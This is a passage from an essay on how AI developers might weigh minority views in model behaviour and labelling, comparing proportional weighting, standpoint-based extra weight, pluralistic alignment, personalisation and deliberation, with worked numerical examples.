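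The wider harms that Kay and colleagues describe also rest largely on argument. They expect people who encounter prejudiced output to trust marginalised groups less, and members of those groups to trust institutions less. They also discuss "testimonial smothering", in which people stop speaking because they expect others to misunderstand or ignore them. Researchers could test part of this by showing participants someone's account of an event, adding a chatbot's contradictory answer for half of them, and comparing how much each half believed the person. Smothering would be harder to detect, because researchers would have to find out what people chose not to say.

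## How much weight a minority view should get

People can lose out when an AI system gives their views too little weight, but that does not settle how much weight those views should get. A developer could weight a group's views by its share of the population, or give them more weight than that. There are good arguments for both approaches, but they apply to different kinds of question.

### The case for proportional weight

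One argument appeals to fairness:

1. How a model behaves affects everyone who uses it.
2. Everyone's interests matter equally.
3. Giving one person's view more weight than another's treats that person's interests as more important.
4. So each person should have an equal say, and a group's weight should match its share of the population.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, because a decision can affect some people far more than others. Suppose a policy would benefit 80 people by 1 unit each and harm another 20 people by 10 units each. With equal votes it passes by 80 to 20, although the total loss is 200 and the total gain only 80. If each vote counts in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose, the policy fails by 200 to 80. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that voting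 with these weights always ranks options by their total benefit, provided that people vote according to their interests. The total can also give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election.

Defenders of equal votes can reply that whoever measures the stakes gains power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to earn extra votes, so people cannot just report their own stakes. They also reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, a proposal that illustrates how unequal votes can favour those who already have influence. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting votes by stakes faces serious objections, and they defend a different criterion.

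Equal votes do not guarantee equal power. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that members of a persistent minority can have less power under strict majority rule, and that formally unequal institutions such as federalism are sometimes necessary to correct this. *Having Enough of a Say* distinguishes giving everyone an equal say from giving everyone enough of a say. A group that has a fifth of the votes and loses every time has a formally equal say, but probably not enough of one.

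Another argument for proportional weight is that it protects against false balance, which means presenting a poorly supported view as if the evidence were evenly divided. Where the evidence is strong, most people who know it will agree. If only 2 of 100 specialists reject a conclusion, a panel with one specialist from each side makes the dissent look 25 times as common as it is.

However, this supports matching the specialists, not the population. If 2 per cent of specialists and 30 per cent of the public share the dissenters' view, a sample that matches the public gives it 15 times as much weight as a sample of specialists would. Counting the people who hold a view also exaggerates the evidence for it when they all rely on the same source, such as one mistaken news report. A developer who can't assess the evidence may still do well to follow the balance of expert opinion, but that is a reason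 to consult experts rather than recruit a demographically representative panel.

### The case for extra weight

Standpoint theory offers a reason to give some people's judgements more than proportional weight:

1. What people experience depends partly on their position in society.
2. People whom a social arrangement harms encounter its effects more often and have more reason to understand them.
3. So they tend to know more about that arrangement, or to judge it better.
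4. Judgements that are more likely to be right should carry more weight.

In *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, Toole (2023) explains the advantage by comparison with two friends who are equally good at splitting a restaurant bill, so neither has reason to trust their own sum over the other's. People have an advantage over others if they have more evidence or better habits for reasoning about it. A designer hired to make a city block accessible may be an expert in design, but someone with a disability may be better placed to say what needs to change.

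The size of the advantage determines how much extra weight it justifies. Suppose a yes-or-no question has two answers that are equally likely beforehand, and people judge it independently. If someone is right with probability p, the best weight for their answer is

ln(p / (1 − p))

If each judgement is weighted by the natural logarithm of its odds of being right, people who are right 80 per cent of the time get a weight of 1.39 and people who are right 60 per cent of the time get 0.41. One of the better-informed judgements is therefore worth about 3.4 of the others. On a panel of ten with two better-informed members, those two would lose if all the others disagreed with them, but would win if one of the others supported them. If they were right no more often than anyone else, they should get no extra weight.

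Group membership is an imperfect guide to who has such an advantage. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Táíwò describes a journalist who offered to hand a story over to him because she did not know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor and did not grow up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. Education, immigration law and prison help determine who gets into influential circles, so the members of a group who get in are often unlike the rest. Táíwò warns of "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged people control its agenda and resources.

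Standpoint theorists largely accept this. Wylie (2003) writes in *Why Standpoint Matters* that any workable version of the theory must reject the idea that oppressed people automatically know better. An advantage depends on circumstances and applies to particular questions. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga likewise treat whether an advantage exists, and how large it is, as empirical questions, and cite supporting evidence from biomedical and social research. The third premise therefore needs evidence for each kind of question.

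Giving a view extra weight also differs from deferring to it. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, argue that people who defer accept a judgement without understanding the reasons for it, and stop inquiring. Someone who defers may be right about one case but fail to recognise the next. Giving someone's testimony extra weight means taking it seriously enough to ask why they believe it, while allowing that they may be wrong. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, similarly holds that a critical standpoint involves interpreting marginalised people's beliefs instead of carelessly accepting them.

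Dissent can be valuable even when dissenters are no more likely than others to be right. People who expect disagreement have to give reasons, and each side has a motive to look for weaknesses in the other's case. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research in which groups whose members disagreed did better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. A panel chosen in proportion to the population may include nobody who would raise a small minority's objection.

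But the same reasoning would also justify including cranks, and more diverse groups do not always perform better. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga report that reviews of many studies found that the overall effect of social diversity ranged from positive to slightly negative. In some experiments, diverse groups solved problems better but felt less comfortable and less certain. The benefit comes from examining objections, so this argument supports including dissenters in the discussion, but not giving an objection extra weight in the final answer once others have examined and refuted it.

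Past exclusion gives developers a different kind of reason to make a special effort to collect what a group knows. If publishers and universities shut a group out for generations, much of what its members knew was never written down, and matching the training data to today's population will not restore it. The exclusion may also continue. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite a study of three decades of US doctoral dissertations, which found that students from under-represented groups were more likely to produce innovative work but that others valued their contributions less.

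A history of exclusion doesn't make any particular claim true, and giving a group's answers extra weight may benefit only its most advantaged members. These objections are weaker against consulting a larger number of the group's members, since a developer can spend more on recruiting people and recording their knowledge without presuming that everything they say is correct. Táíwò also favors building institutions that reach people who are not yet in the room over giving more authority to those who are.

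### Four questions and the rules that suit them

Whether a minority view should get proportional or extra weight depends on if the question has a factual answer, who has evidence about it, and who would be harmed by a mistake.

| Question | Factual answer? | Who has the evidence | Who bears most of the cost of error | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this vaccine safe? | Yes | Researchers, with reports from patients | Patients and people they might infect | Follow the evidence |
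| What do people here use this plant for? | Yes | The people who use it | People who might eat it or treat someone with it | Ask the people who know |
| Is this remark a slur? | Partly | People who know how others use and hear the word | Its targets, or a speaker wrongly accused | Give informed judgements more weight |
| How should a model console a grieving believer? | No single one | Mostly the believer | The believer | Adapt to the person |

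Neither the population's opinion nor a minority's should decide whether a vaccine is safe. Patients can still notice something that researchers missed, such as a side effect in a group that few trials included. Their reports are a reason to investigate, and the investigation can settle the question. In Flint, the residents whose complaints officials dismissed needed laboratories to find out how much lead was in their water. Táíwò describes how they worked with scientists, handed out sampling kits to neighbours, and helped to discredit an official report that had left out two contaminated samples.

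If 1 per cent of a country's people know how villagers use a plant, most people in a proportional sample will not know this. Tilton and Toole mention a similar case, a disabled woman who knows her city's layout and which buildings are accessible because she gets around by scooter. Villagers are the best authority on whether they take the plant for fever, but a clinical trial may be better evidence of whether it works.

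**The slur.** People who know how a community uses a word should have more influence over the estimated probability that a remark is a slur. The cost of error matters separately, because it determines how high that probability must be before a platform removes the remark. If wrongly removing a harmless remark does harm r and leaving a slur in place does harm m, removal is the better choice when the probability is above

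r / (r + m)

If leaving a slur in place and removing a harmless post are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50 per cent. If leaving the slur is four times as harmful, the cut-off falls to 20 per cent. A low cut-off does not always help the group a filter is meant to protect. The classifier that flagged almost half of the non-offensive tweets in African American English harmed largely speakers of that dialect with its false flags.

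Sending a secular message to a grieving believer who wants to pray satisfies nobody, even if most people would prefer a secular message themselves. Giving believers extra weight in training would only mean that other people get religious messages they don't want. A model can avoid both mistakes by responding to what the person has said, or by asking. A bad answer mainly harms the person who receives it, so other people should have little say in what the answer is.

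### Choosing the groups

Giving any group extra weight requires a list of groups, and changing the list can change the result even if nobody's views change. For example, one group might make up 40 per cent of a population and three others 20 per cent each. If a developer weights all four equally, each gets 25 per cent of the total. Merging two of the smaller groups into an "other" category leaves three categories with a third each, so the merged pair's combined weight drops from 50 to 33 per cent. Splitting the largest group into two religious denominations instead raises its combined weight from 25 to 40 per cent.

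A list of demographic categories is never complete, however many are added. Tilton and Toole describe how standpoint theorists first wrote about women in general, then about Black women in particular, while critics pointed out further differences of sexuality, disability and class. If the categories keep dividing, every individual ends up with a separate standpoint. But if the categories stay broad, people whose experience is unusual within their group lose influence to its more typical members.

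An advantage of proportional weight is that it includes groups nobody has thought to name, because a random sample of individuals represents every group in proportion on average. Extra weight helps only the groups that someone has named, usually at the expense of everyone else.

A developer can sometimes avoid group labels by asking about the relevant knowledge directly, such as whether a rater speaks a dialect or has used a plant. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* notes that social position may still be a useful stand-in for sources of knowledge that nobody can observe. Demographic categories are therefore most useful when a developer does not know what to ask, but this is also when it is hardest to check whether the categories are the right ones.

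### Alternatives to a single answer

Much of the dispute about weight arises because a model gives everyone the same answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three alternatives.

"Overton pluralism" means giving all the reasonable answers to a question. It takes its name from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A developer may also rule out answers for other reasons, such as safety.

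This definition only partly protects small groups. What villagers know about a plant could qualify because there is evidence for it, but a value held by only 1 per cent of people might not. Too wide a range of reasonable answers creates false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but note that language models at the time were poor at this. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend presenting views equally when they are equally justified, and in proportion to their support when there is a justified consensus.

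Listing several views also takes space, so it suits a question about tax policy better than a yes-or-no decision about a remark. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give answers that list several views. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise those models' outputs.

**Answers that adapt to the user.** A model has "steerable pluralism" if it can faithfully answer from a specified perspective, such as a religion or a school of philosophy. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* also includes personalisation in this category. This approach suits the grieving believer well, but a developer still has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt. Somebody who distrusts vaccines should get the same account of vaccine safety as everybody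 else.

In "distributional pluralism", a model gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population would. This is useful for simulating a survey, but less so for advising people. If 10 per cent of the population believes that a safe vaccine is dangerous, the model would tell about one user in ten that it is. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a common but harmful opinion would appear often, and ask which population a general chatbot should match. Most users would also see only one answer, with no sign that others received a different one.

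### Personal preferences instead of pooled ones

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers should stop training models for an average user who may not exist. A personalised model could suit people who disagree about, for example, how direct its answers should be. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a set of tests for personalised language tasks, compared with models without personalisation.

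Personalisation works best for choices that affect only the user. Two people can use different chatbots, but if they share a forum, a moderator has to decide for both of them whether a remark stays up. Personalisation also has risks.

- **Stereotyping.** Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can flatten the differences between the people they describe. Learning from an individual's own choices is better than guessing from their religion or nationality. But a new user has no history, so the model has to ask, guess or fall back on a default.
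- **Privacy.** A system can infer someone's politics, health or sexual orientation from apparently harmless preferences. Gârbacea recommends collecting only the data that personalisation needs and letting users inspect, correct or delete what the system has learned. These controls reduce the risk, but detailed personalisation still requires detailed information.
- **Reinforcing what users already believe.** A model that learns what someone likes to hear may stop challenging them, and may make their current values so comfortable that they never consider others. Gârbacea replies that developers can require some diversity of views, and that many users do not want to be trapped in a bubble. Pooling can narrow opinion too. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

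Gârbacea therefore proposes "bounded personalization", which has three levels. Tone, format and level of detail can vary freely, personalization on value-laden topics and in emotionally charged conversations needs safeguards, and factual accuracy and protection from harm must be the same for everyone. The reply to the grieving believer would fall partly into the middle level, since a model could adopt the person's religious language but should be careful about encouraging despair.

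These limits settle the vaccine case, but they raise the question of weight again, because someone has to decide which claims are factual, which topics are sensitive and what counts as harm. Those decisions also apply to people who disagree with them. Gârbacea suggests making the decisions through open deliberation and letting people challenge the results.

### What deliberation can do that counting cannot

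Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that better ways of counting votes cannot recover everything people lose by working alone. They imagine an evaluator who notices a subtle privacy risk in a model's answer because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it to identify a person. Her colleagues do not know of these datasets, so they rate the answer as safe.

If one of ten evaluators sees a risk that the others miss, she loses the vote nine to one. Her vote would have to count more than nine times as much as each of the others to change the result. If the developer gave every lone dissenter that much weight, careless and mistaken dissenters would win too. But if she can explain the risk, her colleagues can check it and change their minds, and her vote needs no extra weight.

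Fazelpour and Fleisher also criticise methods designed to protect minorities by looking for statements on which different groups already agree, because participants may never have to answer one another's reasons. Deliberation can also give people reason to put less weight on a minority view, for example if a dissenter has no evidence or several people turn out to be repeating the same rumour.

Discussion takes time and can suppress dissent as well as test it. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe research in which people in socially similar groups kept quiet to avoid conflict or assumed others already knew what they knew. A group that values disagreement and gives its members roughly equal standing is more likely to benefit. Adding one person from a marginalised group to an unwelcoming team may set that person up to fail.

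Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest arranging who sees whose views, so that people encounter disagreement where it is most useful. A developer could do this without holding a meeting about every label, for instance by showing the nine evaluators the dissenter's written explanation and letting them vote again. This would cost much more than collecting ten independent ratings, so it makes most sense where a mistake would be serious or where the people most likely to know disagree with everyone else.

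Deliberation cannot resolve every disagreement, because two people may understand each other perfectly and still want different things from a model. When the model can't give each of them a separate answer, the developer has to decide how much each view should count.
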